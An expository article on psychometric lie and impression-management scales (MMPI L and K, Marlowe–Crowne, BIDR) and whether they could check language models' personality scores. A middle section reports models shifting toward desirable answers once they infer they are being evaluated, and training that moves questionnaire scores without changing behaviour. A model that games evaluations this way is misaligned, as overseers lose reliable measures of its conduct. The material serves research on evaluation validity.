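# Lie scales and impression-management scales as checks on language model trait scores

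## Trait questionnaires, distorted answers and trained language models

A validity scale is a set of questionnaire items, or an index computed from the answers, that psychologists use to judge whether they can interpret the rest of a test. The best known belong to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire. One kind, the lie scale, counts claims to rare virtues and denials of common faults. Nearly everybody has lost their temper at some point, so a person who denies this and a dozen similar failings is probably describing themselves too favorably.

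Researchers now give personality questionnaires to large language models, and some of the models answer much as an ideal person would. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey of this research (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes OpenAI's GPT models as high in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism, with Meta's LLaMA models nearer the middle. A model with a flattering profile may really be considerate and even-tempered with its users, or its training may only have taught it which answers such a person gives, and either would produce the same scores. Validity scales are an obvious tool to try, since psychologists built them for a similar problem in people.

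### From an answer to a trait score

One questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection, contains 50 statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The statements cover the Big Five, the broad traits used in much personality research: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry, anger and low mood). Of the ten statements about agreeableness, six describe an agreeable person ("Take time out for others") and four describe the opposite ("Insult people").

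Psychologists call the four opposites reverse-scored items. Under the IPIP scoring rule, "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on an ordinary item and 1 point on a reverse-scored one, so a person who rates "Insult people" as "Very Inaccurate" gains 5 points for agreeableness. The points from the ten items add up to a trait score between 10 and 50. Two other questionnaires recur in research on language models. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items and averages the ratings instead of adding them. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, with a 120-item short form.

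A score of 44 means little until one knows what other people score. Norms supply this: they are the results of a large comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that adults average 38 and that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 6. Then 44 lies one standard deviation above the mean. A T score expresses the same position on a scale where the mean is 50 and each standard deviation counts for 10 points:

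T = 50 + 10 × (44 − 38) / 6 = 60

The IPIP guidance on interpretation suggests treating scores within half a standard deviation of the mean as average, which includes about 38% of people if the scores follow a bell curve. A standardized effect size is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. If people who are trying to impress average 44, people answering honestly average 38, and the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is 6/6, or 1.0.

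Good human norms exist for the IPIP-NEO. In *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland*, Twomey and Johnson (2022) built free tables, split by age, from 18,591 people. But IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* warns that most ready-made norms mislead even for people, because researchers can rarely show that their sample represents the population used for the norms. A language model belongs to no human population, so a T score of 60 shows only where its total would fall among human totals. Norms also include any distortion in the answers used to build them. According to *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms*, men underreport depressive symptoms compared with women, so test makers need separate tables for the sexes. The average in the men's table already includes this underreporting.

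### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, whether over repeated sittings or across the items about one trait. The usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average inter-item correlation of .30 have an alpha of .81. For comparison, *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) cites a mean alpha of .80 for the scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO.

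An agreeableness score is valid if it reflects agreeableness. Testing this requires an external criterion, meaning evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as ratings by people who know the respondent or a record of what the respondent did. Expectations should be modest, because in people the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds .20 (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*).

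A questionnaire can be highly reliable and have almost no validity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them 30 times to each of 25 models. The items formed five scales, each with an alpha of at least .93. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same characteristics. Their ratings correlated .09 on average with the models' self-reports, though the correlation for verbosity was .40.

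### Style and substance

Part of a score comes from what the respondent is really like, called its substance, and part comes from a way of answering, called its style. Several ways of answering can distort a score, and two agreeableness items are enough to show how their effects differ.

| Respondent | Rating of "Take time out for others" | Rating of "Insult people" | Points for agreeableness (2 to 10) |
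|---|---|---|---|
| Kind person, answering truthfully | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Unkind person who wants to look kind | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Unkind person who believes they are kind | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Person who agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Person who answers at random | any | any | 6 on average |

Reverse-scored items can be used to identify respondents who agree with everything. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use them to calculate the trait and the response bias separately. Let F be the average raw rating on ordinary items and R the average raw rating on reverse-scored items, with 3 as the midpoint of the scale. The trait estimate is 3 + (F − R)/2, and the bias towards one end of the scale is (F + R)/2 − 3. A respondent who fully agrees with every item (F = R = 5) gets a trait estimate of 3 and a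 bias of +2.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. A bias toward agreeing or disagreeing with items regardless of their content accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, against 9 to 16% of the differences between people. An earlier paper, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, had already found that models agreed with both an item and its reverse. The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-scored items, alpha among the models reached .85 to .96, while on balanced questionnaires the correlation between items fell to about zero. Most of the 56 were open models of modest size, and the bias was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary ones.

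Random answering produces inconsistent answers, and large surveys routinely screen for them. Removing duplicates and inattentive, incomplete or inconsistent responses cut Johnson's online sample from 23,994 sets of answers to 21,588.

Socially desirable responding means giving answers that make the respondent look good, whether or not they are true. It passes both checks. The unkind person who wants to look kind gets a trait estimate of 5 and a bias of 0, just like the kind one. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their arithmetic counts desirability as trait. Psychologists distinguish impression management, which is socially desirable responding aimed at an audience, from self-deceptive enhancement, a favourable self-description that the respondent believes. People can also be wrong about themselves without flattery, for example by underrating their own patience, which is plain error.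 The first three respondents in the table cannot be distinguished by their ratings alone, so lie scales use extra items to try to distinguish them.

### How a language model takes a questionnaire

A language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt. To administer a questionnaire, a researcher's program sends a prompt containing instructions, the answer options and an item, then extracts the rating from the reply. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives each model a standard instruction prompt, then presents the items one by one in their original order, and repeats the whole battery over several independent runs. In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues started a new conversation for every item so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

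The answer format also affects the result. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) offered the same scale as numbers, as phrases and as letters, and had to discard roughly 6–10% of replies because they ignored the format. They also trained models further on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. This made the questionnaire answers more reliable, reducing their spread by about 15–33%. It did not make them more valid, as no version of any model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, compared with 1 for guessing.

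Repeated runs also complicate effect sizes. A thousand runs of one model are like one respondent taking the test a thousand times, and their scores may vary far less than those of a thousand people. Dividing a six-point change by that smaller spread gives a much larger effect size than dividing it by the human standard deviation, so a report of a model's effect size should state which standard deviation it uses.

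### How training moves the answers

Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This further training can change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire even if the training data contains no questionnaires, because a model that learns to write patient, friendly replies also learns to describe itself as patient and friendly. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on socially desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) followed one model through both stages and found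 that instruction tuning accounted for most of the change in its trait scores. That model's preference data had a balanced number of high-trait and low-trait examples, so the content of the data may matter more than the training method.

Some developers set out the character they want in a constitution, a text that describes how the assistant should behave. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training on such a text, which strengthened the desired traits and weakened opposing ones. The evaluation relied on the traits the models favoured in practice instead of on self-report. Training can also target the questionnaire itself. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) start from a desired profile and use the scoring key to work out which answers would produce it. Maximum agreeableness, for example, requires a 5 on "Take time out for others" and a 1 on "Insult people", and the training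 rewards exactly those digits.

Current models can identify the trait a questionnaire item measures and choose answers that produce a given score. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires. The models matched items to traits with an average accuracy score of .94 out of 1. When asked for answers that would earn a given item score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, attribute part of this to item wording that reveals the trait. These results don't prove that models produce target scores without being asked, but *The Personality Trap* (2026) summarizes evidence that models shift towards desirable answers once they can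 infer that they are being evaluated.

### Optimization artifacts

An optimization artifact is a trait score that training has moved without a matching change in behaviour outside the questionnaire. Establishing one requires measuring both the trait score and behaviour on an external criterion relevant to the same trait, before and after the training. A high score alone does not establish an artifact, nor does a weak correlation between scores and behaviour across many models. The definition does not require that the developer wanted the result or that the model is hiding anything.

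In an invented example, two copies of a model each score 33 out of 50 on agreeableness, and each insults the user in 20 of 100 test conversations with rude customers. A developer trains copy A on thousands of difficult conversations and copy B on questionnaire items with their ideal answers. The two copies now give identical answers to the questionnaire, scoring 46 and rating "Insult people" as "Very Inaccurate". Copy A insults the user in 2 of 100 conversations, and copy B in 19. Only copy B's score is an optimization artifact, because its behavior barely changed.

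In practice, the effects of training do not divide so neatly by method. When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire component from their training, judges who read dialogues between two simulated speakers identified the one with more of a trait only 51.3% of the time, down from 75.3% and close to the 50% expected by chance. Training on answers had therefore changed conversation too, though it was combined with training on dialogues. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used preference training to push models towards "Thinking" or "Feeling", two poles of the Myers–Briggs personality typology. The questionnaire answers moved as intended, and the models' conduct also changed. In a film recommendation task, the Feeling version of one small Llama model asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the Thinking version.

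*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern, with instruction-tuned models scoring higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than their base versions. The paper puts the openness gap at about 1.5 standard deviations, but its coefficients come from a logistic regression and measure log-odds, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Across the tuned models, trait scores predicted behaviour poorly. Prompting a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but barely changed how often it gave up its view of a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. This result concerns prompting rather than training, and giving way to a user is a debatable measure of agreeableness, but it does show that questionnaire answers can change with little change in behaviour.

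A validity scale would help if it gave different readings for copies A and B. Whether it could depends on whether validity scales detect distortion in people and whether what they detect also exists in language models. A person who fakes a good impression usually knows something about their own faults and has an audience in mind. Copy B may do neither, and may only have learned to give the answers that its training rewarded.

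## How the MMPI's L and K scales were built and scored

The psychologist Starke Hathaway and the neurologist J. C. McKinley built the MMPI at the University of Minnesota in the late 1930s and early 1940s, mainly to aid psychiatric diagnosis. Respondents to the original version answered "true" or "false" to 566 statements. Ten clinical scales covered depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. Four other measures assessed how the person took the test: the number of unanswered items and the L, F and K scales. L counts how many common faults the person denies. K is a less obvious measure of defensiveness, and psychologists also used it to adjust five of the clinical scores.

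### Why the inventory needed validity scales

Earlier inventories mostly took answers at face value. Pearson's *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a textbook chapter, describes the Woodworth Personal Data Sheet, which two psychologists devised during the First World War to screen recruits. They chose its 116 yes-or-no questions by their own judgement of what indicated mental instability. Normal people gave about 10 pathological answers. Anyone who gave 20 or more was supposed to see a psychiatrist, so a recruit could pass by denying symptoms.

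Judgement was also a poor guide to how people answer. On the Bernreuter Personality Inventory, a questionnaire from the early 1930s, 69% of normal people said that they were critical of others, compared with 32% of neurotic patients. Hathaway and McKinley therefore used empirical keying, keeping an item only if patients with a given diagnosis answered it differently from other people. For the hypochondriasis scale, they compared 50 patients who worried excessively about their health with several groups who did not. In the chapter's worked example, 81% of normal people and 34% of the patients agree that their health is usually good. Hathaway and McKinley required a gap of only twice its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance), and this gap is almost seven times its standard error. Answering "false" to such an item therefore adds a point to the hypochondriasis score.

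Empirical keying does not require true answers. Schizophrenic patients were more likely than normal people to deny crossing the street to avoid people, and that denial is a useful sign whether or not it is true. But the method works only if new respondents approach the test as the original patients did. A patient who wants a job can answer as healthy people do and get a healthy score. *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (University of Minnesota Press, 2015), a set of training slides, lists employment screening, custody disputes and court-ordered evaluations among the settings where distortion is common.

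In 1935, Doncaster Humm and Guy Wadsworth made a first attempt at checking individual answer sheets by counting the "no" answers to their 318 questions and rejecting any sheet with fewer than 132 or more than 214. Hathaway and his colleague Paul Meehl considered three better methods in 1946. The first was to repeat items and look for contradictions. The second, which L uses, was to ask respondents whether they had virtues that almost nobody has. The third was to compare people who answer appropriately with people told to distort their answers. K came from a variant of the third method that used real patients instead of people told to fake.

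### Validity first, clinical scales second

Psychologists read the validity scales before the clinical ones. Alperin (1995), in *Development of a K-correction Factor for the MMPI-A*, describes a widely used sequence from the psychologist Roger Greene. The examiner first counts unanswered items, and if there are 30 or more, the person should retake the test. The examiner then checks whether the answers are consistent with each other. Next, the examiner looks for overreporting, the exaggeration of symptoms, and for underreporting, and reads the clinical scales last. Pearson's *MMPI-3 Interpretation Worksheet* (2019), written for the current edition, keeps the same order, and Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, applies it to language models' statements of confidence, with indices named after L and K.

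The order of the checks matters because each one relies on the one before. Someone who answers at random will, on average, give the self-flattering answer to half of the 15 L items, and the resulting score of 7 or 8 would look like dishonesty. An examiner who has already found the answers inconsistent will not misread the score that way.

### The L scale

Hathaway and McKinley chose the 15 L items by reasoning rather than empirical keying, drawing on Hartshorne and May's 1920s research on deceit among schoolchildren. Each item is an admission of a small fault that nearly everyone has, such as telling an occasional lie. A test-taker who denies the fault by answering "false" earns a point.

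Denying a single fault proves little, since some people really do lack it, but denying many faults is stronger evidence of inaccurate answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten truly lacks each fault and that the faults are unrelated to each other. An honest person would then score 1.5 on average, and only about one honest person in 30,000 would score 8 or more. If even one respondent in a hundred claims virtues falsely, most people with such a score are not describing themselves accurately. In reality the faults are related, so honest people get high scores more often than this calculation suggests. For example, a person whose upbringing discouraged lying probably learned to control their temper too.

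The training slides call the L items "obvious". A respondent who wonders why a psychiatric test asks about trivial lies can guess that denying every fault looks suspicious, and a coached respondent already knows this. Either respondent can admit several small faults and still deny every symptom that matters.

*25 Historical Highlights* (Butcher and Nelson, 2018) summarizes a 1967 study of 1,805 people that fits this account. People with more education more often had high K scores, and among people with equal K scores, the better educated had lower L scores. Education may help people recognize what the L items are meant to detect, though it may also make them more comfortable admitting small faults. In either case, the same L score means something different for a professor than for someone who left school early.

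### How Meehl and Hathaway derived K

K grew out of N, an earlier scale that Meehl built for his doctoral thesis. He compared healthy people who had abnormal profiles with psychiatric patients who had matching profiles, and looked for items that the two groups answered differently. Using N reduced the number of healthy people misclassified as ill. But many of its items also reflected real psychiatric problems, so it made severely ill patients look healthier than they were.

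To build the K scale, Meehl and Hathaway selected 25 male and 25 female patients who had diagnoses such as alcoholism and psychopathic personality but normal profiles, with no clinical scale at a T score of 70 or above. These diagnoses should have produced high clinical scores. All 50 patients also had T scores of at least 60 on L, which suggested that defensiveness explained their normal profiles.

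Meehl and Hathaway then compared these patients' answers on every item in the inventory with those of the original normal sample. They kept the 22 items on which the two groups differed by at least 30 percentage points. For instance, if 45% of the normal sample and 80% of the patients had denied being hurt by criticism, that item would have qualified, and the denial would have earned a point.

The 22 items worked adequately for most patients, but people with severe depression or schizophrenia tended to score low on them, so using the scale to adjust their profiles would have understated their illness. To correct this, Meehl and Hathaway looked for items that normal men trained in psychology answered the same way even when told to fake a good or bad impression. They chose eight of these that separated depressed and schizophrenic patients from normal people. The eight items bring the total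 to 30 and raise the K scores of severely ill patients, so part of a K score does not measure defensiveness.

To check the K scale, Meehl and Hathaway took borderline profiles, with clinical scores between 65 and 80, and guessed that anyone with a K score above 50 was a patient. This rule correctly identified 72% of male patients and 61% of normal men, and 66% of female patients and 59% of normal women. A second study classified 85% correctly.

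Unlike L, K was built without anyone deciding in advance what a defensive answer looks like. Many of its items concern emotional control and sensitivity, and their purpose is harder to guess. But deriving K depended on hospital diagnoses, which showed that the patients' normal profiles were misleading. The patients were also chosen for their raised L scores, which left out anyone who had hidden their symptoms while answering the L items candidly. To derive a similar scale for language models, researchers would first need a group of models whose flattering answers they had already compared with behaviour.

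### The K correction

Meehl and Hathaway wanted to use K to correct clinical scores as well as to flag suspicious profiles. If defensive people admit fewer symptoms than they have, adding points for defensiveness might make up for the symptoms they leave out. In 1948 McKinley, Hathaway and Meehl tried adding different fractions of K to each clinical scale, and kept the fraction that best separated patients with the relevant diagnosis from the normal sample. The correction improved five scales. If two people gave the same answers to the clinical items but had K scores of 10 and 20, the second would get higher corrected scores on those five scales.

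| Clinical scale | Uncorrected score (both respondents) | Fraction of K added | Corrected score if K = 10 | Corrected score if K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypochondriasis | 6 | 0.5 | 11 | 16 |
| Psychopathic deviate (conflict with social rules) | 16 | 0.4 | 20 | 24 |
| Psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive doubt) | 12 | 1.0 | 22 | 32 |
| Schizophrenia | 12 | 1.0 | 22 | 32 |
| Hypomania (overactivity and excitability) | 16 | 0.2 | 18 | 20 |

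The examiner converts each corrected score to a T score, using norms that include the same correction. If corrected psychasthenia scores average 27 in the normal sample, with a standard deviation of 5, the first respondent has a T score of 50 + 10 × (22 − 27)/5 = 40, and the second has 60. The correction places them two standard deviations apart, although they admitted the same number of symptoms.

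Greene pointed out that two people can also reach the same corrected score in different ways. A third respondent who admits 22 psychasthenia symptoms and has a K score of 10 also gets 32. Someone who reports many symptoms openly can therefore get the same corrected score as someone who reports few but seems defensive. If the person who reports few is in fact well adjusted, the correction has added 20 points for symptoms that do not exist.

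McKinley and colleagues warned that their fractions were best for distinguishing Minnesota psychiatric inpatients from the local normal sample, and that other uses might need different values. When Heilbrun recalculated the fractions for college students in 1963, several changed considerably, and the hysteria scale, which has no correction in the standard scheme, received a negative one. By then the correction was routine. The test's publisher had printed it on the profile sheets in 1948, and clinicians kept applying it even though, as Alperin reports, studies of whether it improved accuracy gave mixed results.

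### F and the consistency scales

F works in the opposite direction from L and K. Each of its 64 original items is scored for an answer that no more than 10% of the normal sample gave. The items cover a wide range of subjects so that no single unusual experience or interest produces a high score. People who exaggerate their symptoms score high, but so do those who answer at random, misread the items or are severely ill. Psychologists later added a scale called FP to the MMPI-2, the 1989 revision, to help identify the severely ill. Its 27 items are scored for answers that are rare even among psychiatric inpatients. If F is high and FP is below 70, severe illness or distress is the more likely explanation.

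The 1989 revision introduced two consistency scales, whose scores don't depend on whether an answer is flattering. VRIN, for Variable Response Inconsistency, uses pairs of items with similar or opposite content and counts contradictory answers. A T score above 80 means the profile is uninterpretable. TRIN, for True Response Inconsistency, uses 20 pairs with opposite content to find people who answer "true" or "false" regardless of the item's content. Meyer and colleagues rely on the same principle to separate trait from bias in language models.

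TRIN is essential for interpreting L and K because "false" is the defensive answer to all 15 L items and to 29 of the 30 K items. Someone who answers "false" to every item scores 15 on L and 29 on K and looks extremely defensive, while someone who answers "true" to every item scores 0 and 1 and looks unusually candid. Many of the models Meyer and colleagues tested tended to agree with items regardless of content, which alone would lower their L scores.

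Someone who carefully presents an ideal self still passes VRIN, TRIN and F. To detect such people, clinicians look for high L and K scores with an F score below 50, which Alperin describes as the "most closed" pattern.

### What a high score can mean

Once TRIN has ruled out indiscriminate "false" answers, a high L score still has several possible explanations. University of Minnesota Press lists intentional underreporting, lack of insight and a very traditional outlook. The last need not involve distortion. A person from a strict home, or one who follows demanding religious rules, may really lie and lose their temper less often than most people. They may also see admitting a fault as more serious than other respondents do, and so deny a few faults they do have.

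Psychological well-being is the main alternative to defensiveness as an explanation for high K scores. A calm person who copes well with criticism will truthfully deny being hurt by it. Psychologists disagree about how much of a typical K score well-being explains. In a 1971 study by Adams, which Butcher and Nelson summarize, the parents of children at a psychiatric clinic received either a warm or a cold introduction to the test. The cold introduction produced higher K scores, which suggests that K depends partly on the situation. But the parents who got the warm introduction admitted few additional psychiatric problems. Adams concluded that a high K score is better understood as an assertion of health than as a cover for symptoms.

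Personality may also influence how people take the test. A 2002 study of 84 criminal defendants found that scores on the MMPI-2 validity scales correlated with personality disorder scores on a different questionnaire. If a grandiose person describes themselves in grandiose terms, their answering style is a symptom, and discarding the profile as invalid would lose information.

Clinicians can sometimes narrow down the explanations for a defensive profile by testing again. In a 2010 study by Walfish, 59% of professionals being evaluated for fitness to work produced MMPI-2 profiles too defensive to interpret. After feedback and a request to be more open, 90% of the repeat profiles were valid, and scores on separate measures of depression, anxiety and anger also changed. Good adjustment and a strict upbringing do not easily explain so large a change, since neither disappears between two tests.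 The second set of answers may still be inaccurate, because people told they seemed too healthy may admit to more problems than they have.

A high L or K score therefore shows that the absence of symptoms on the clinical scales is weak evidence of health, but not that the person is ill or lying. *A Validity Scale Sign Calling for Caution in the Interpretation of MMPIs* studied psychiatric inpatients and counted a profile as defensive if L or K was above 70, or if both were above 60. Judges who read the clinical scales mistook most of the psychotic patients with defensive profiles for nonpsychotic.

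### L and K in later versions

The MMPI-2 has 567 items and kept L at 15 and K at 30. It also kept the K correction, but the revised manual also gives uncorrected T scores, and Pearson offers an uncorrected profile alongside the standard one. The adolescent version, published in 1992, omitted the correction because nobody had shown that fractions derived from adults suited younger people.

In 1995 Butcher and Han added a third measure of underreporting to the MMPI-2, the Superlative Self-Presentation scale, or S. They found its 50 items by comparing the answers of applicants for airline flight crew jobs, who had a strong reason to look well adjusted, with those of the normal sample. The items cover topics such as serenity, patience and faith in human goodness. Butcher and Han hoped S would be harder to distort deliberately than L.

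The MMPI-2-RF, a restructured form from 2008, reduced the test to 338 items and L and K to 14 each. It renamed L, the "Lie" scale, as L-r, or Uncommon Virtues, which identifies the denial of common shortcomings. K, the "Correction" scale, became K-r, or Adjustment Validity, which *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* defines as identifying claims of unrealistically good psychological adjustment. The restructured clinical scales have no K correction, so K-r serves only as a validity scale.

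*Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, a study of medical and psychiatric patients, counts a T score of 80 or more on L-r, or 70 or more on K-r, as definite underreporting. The norms show that people claim good adjustment much more readily than uncommon virtues. In a sample profile in Oxford University Press' *MMPI-2-RF Score Report*, claiming 3 uncommon virtues on L-r gives a T score of 52, which is about average, while 4 points for good adjustment on K-r give only 38, more than one standard deviation below the mean.

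The MMPI-3, published in 2020, keeps both scales under the names Uncommon Virtues and Adjustment Validity and again labels them L and K. It has new norms and, according to a sample report from Pearson (2019), uses a single set for men and women to calculate T scores. It also omits the K correction. An examiner who finds a high K score can treat the clinical scores with more caution but no longer adds points to them.

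## How social desirability scales separate impression management from self-deception

Psychologists working outside the clinic developed social desirability scales to measure self-flattery in ordinary respondents, such as students and job applicants. The scales could be given alongside any questionnaire. Early ones gave a single score, but later ones score impression management and self-deceptive enhancement separately.

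### Edwards and the desirability of items

In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable various traits were, then measured how likely students in another group were to say each trait described them. The two measures correlated very highly, according to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*.

This finding could mean that people claim traits because they are desirable, or that desirable traits are common, since most people are reasonably honest and friendly. The correlation is also calculated across items, so it does not identify which people flatter themselves. To identify them, Edwards built a 39-item scale. He took the items from the MMPI's F, L and K scales and an anxiety questionnaire, and kept only those that ten judges unanimously classed as desirable or undesirable.

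Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that many of these items describe symptoms. A student who denies sleeping badly or worrying about misfortunes earns points for social desirability, but most students really don't have these problems. K has the same weakness. Among 37 students, Edwards's scale correlated −.80 with the MMPI's psychasthenia scale, close to the maximum that the two scales' reliability allows, so it was measuring almost the same thing as a clinical scale, in reverse.

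### The Marlowe–Crowne scale

Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe looked for items about conduct that people approve of but rarely achieve, or disapprove of but commonly engage in. They also wanted items for which neither answer would suggest mental illness. Respondents earn a point for answering "true" to "I have never intensely disliked anyone" and another for answering "false" to "I like to gossip at times". The MMPI's L scale uses the same idea, but Crowne and Marlowe thought their own items were probably less extreme.

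Crowne and Marlowe began with 50 items and asked ten judges which answer to each a college student would consider desirable. At least nine of the ten agreed on 47 items. Ten more judges rated how much maladjustment the undesirable answers implied, from 1 (extremely well adjusted) to 5 (extremely maladjusted). The new items averaged 2.8 and Edwards's items averaged 3.9. Crowne and Marlowe then gave the 47 items to 76 students and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low scorers.

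The finished scale was reliable, with an internal consistency of .88 and a correlation of .89 between two sittings a month apart. It correlated only .35 with Edwards's scale, and the two scales had quite different correlations with the MMPI.

| MMPI or related scale | Correlation with Edwards's scale | Correlation with the Marlowe–Crowne scale |
|---|---|---|
| L | .22 | .54 |
| K | .65 | .40 |
| Psychasthenia | −.80 | −.30 |
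| Schizophrenia | −.77 | −.40 |
| Manifest anxiety | −.75 | −.25 |

Each figure is imprecise with so few students, but chance does not easily explain the gap between −.80 and −.30. The correlation with L is less impressive than it looks, because Crowne and Marlowe's scale repeats one L item exactly and four more in slightly different words.

On the Marlowe–Crowne scale, a respondent earns points on 18 items by answering "true" and on 15 by answering "false". This is a clear improvement on L, where answering "false" to everything earns the maximum score. Someone who does that on the Marlowe–Crowne scores 15, someone who answers "true" throughout scores 18, and someone who answers at random averages 16.5. The average among 120 students was 13.7, with a standard deviation of 5.8. All three careless respondents would therefore look slightly more self-flattering than a typical student, so an examiner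 still needs a separate check for consistency.

Crowne and Marlowe saw a high score as a sign of a need for approval, not merely as distortion. Crowne recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1991 that they thought anyone who made such extreme claims must badly want other people's approval. If so, high scorers should also give way more easily to social pressure, and a series of conformity experiments found that they did. One participant who had gone along with the group almost every time explained afterwards that this was teamwork. Crowne and Marlowe later decided that high scorers were also protecting a fragile self-esteem.

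Crowne therefore objected to the scale's most common use, "decontaminating" other questionnaires by removing high scorers or adjusting their results. If defensiveness is part of someone's personality, removing defensive people leaves a biased sample. *Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026) describes Uziel's more favourable interpretation from 2010, that people with high impression management scores are good at controlling themselves in company and do not depend on approval. Perinelli's own study followed 2,648 Dutch people over six annual surveys with a ten-item scale and found that they largely kept their positions relative to one another. The scores therefore reflect something lasting about a person, but this could be real virtues or a settled habit of exaggerating them.

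### Paulhus's two components

Another widely used measure was the lie scale that Hans and Sybil Eysenck included in the Eysenck Personality Inventory in 1964. Like L, it asks about desirable but uncommon conduct. Testers often treated anyone who scored above a cut-off on such a scale as a possible faker. But researchers kept finding low correlations between these scales, which suggested that they did not all measure the same tendency.

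In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), Paulhus ran a factor analysis on data from undergraduates. This statistical method finds groups of measures whose scores rise and fall together. The common scales formed two groups, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. According to *Comparing Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (Stöber, Dette and Musch, 2002), Edwards's scale belongs with self-deception, the Eysenck lie scale belongs with impression management, and the Marlowe–Crowne scale correlates substantially with both. This helps explain why the Edwards and Marlowe–Crowne scales correlated only .35.

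Factor analysis shows that the scales divide into groups but not why. To test whether the groups reflect impression management and self-deception, Paulhus compared people who answered anonymously with people who answered publicly. Someone who wants to impress others has little reason to exaggerate when nobody can identify them, whereas someone who believes their own flattering answers should give them in either case. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* reports that scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public. Paulhus recommended that researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception. An inflated but sincere view of oneself is arguably part of one's personality, so correcting for it would remove some of what a personality questionnaire is meant to measure.

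The existing questionnaires were poorly suited to measuring the two components. Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur had written one for self-deception and one for deceiving others in 1978. Respondents could score on the first only by denying bad qualities and on the second only by claiming good ones, so a person who agreed with every item would have appeared free of self-deception but very dishonest with others.

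Paulhus rewrote some of these items and added new ones to make the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR). It has 40 statements, 20 for each component. On each scale, respondents earn points by agreeing with ten statements and disagreeing with the other ten. For example, agreeing with "I always know why I like things" counts towards self-deceptive enhancement, and disagreeing with "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit" counts towards impression management.

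### Extreme answers or all answers

Respondents usually rate each BIDR statement from 1 ("not true") to 7 ("very true"). For items that earn points for disagreement, the scorer first subtracts the rating from 8. Under continuous scoring, the scorer then adds up the ratings, so a 20-item scale runs from 20 to 140. Under dichotomous scoring, each 6 or 7 earns one point and every other rating earns nothing, so the same scale runs from 0 to 20.

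The two methods can rank the same people differently. Suppose that Anna and Boris answer six impression management items.

| Statement | Anna's rating | Anna after reversal | Boris's rating | Boris after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids listening to private conversations | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Always obeys the law | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Never covers up mistakes | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sometimes breaks the speed limit | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
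| Has spoken badly of a friend | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Sometimes lies | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| **Continuous score** | | **30** | | **27** |
| **Dichotomous score** | | **0** | | **3** |

Anna looks more self-flattering under continuous scoring and Boris under dichotomous scoring. Paulhus preferred the dichotomous method because only people who exaggerate about already desirable conduct can score high. But Boris openly admits three faults, and he may really be a careful driver who obeys the law. Anna makes herself look slightly good on every item, yet earns no points under the dichotomous method. Stöber and colleagues raise the same concern that counting only extreme answers misses people who flatter themselves but avoid the ends of the scale. They add that it may count a preference for extreme answers as social desirability.

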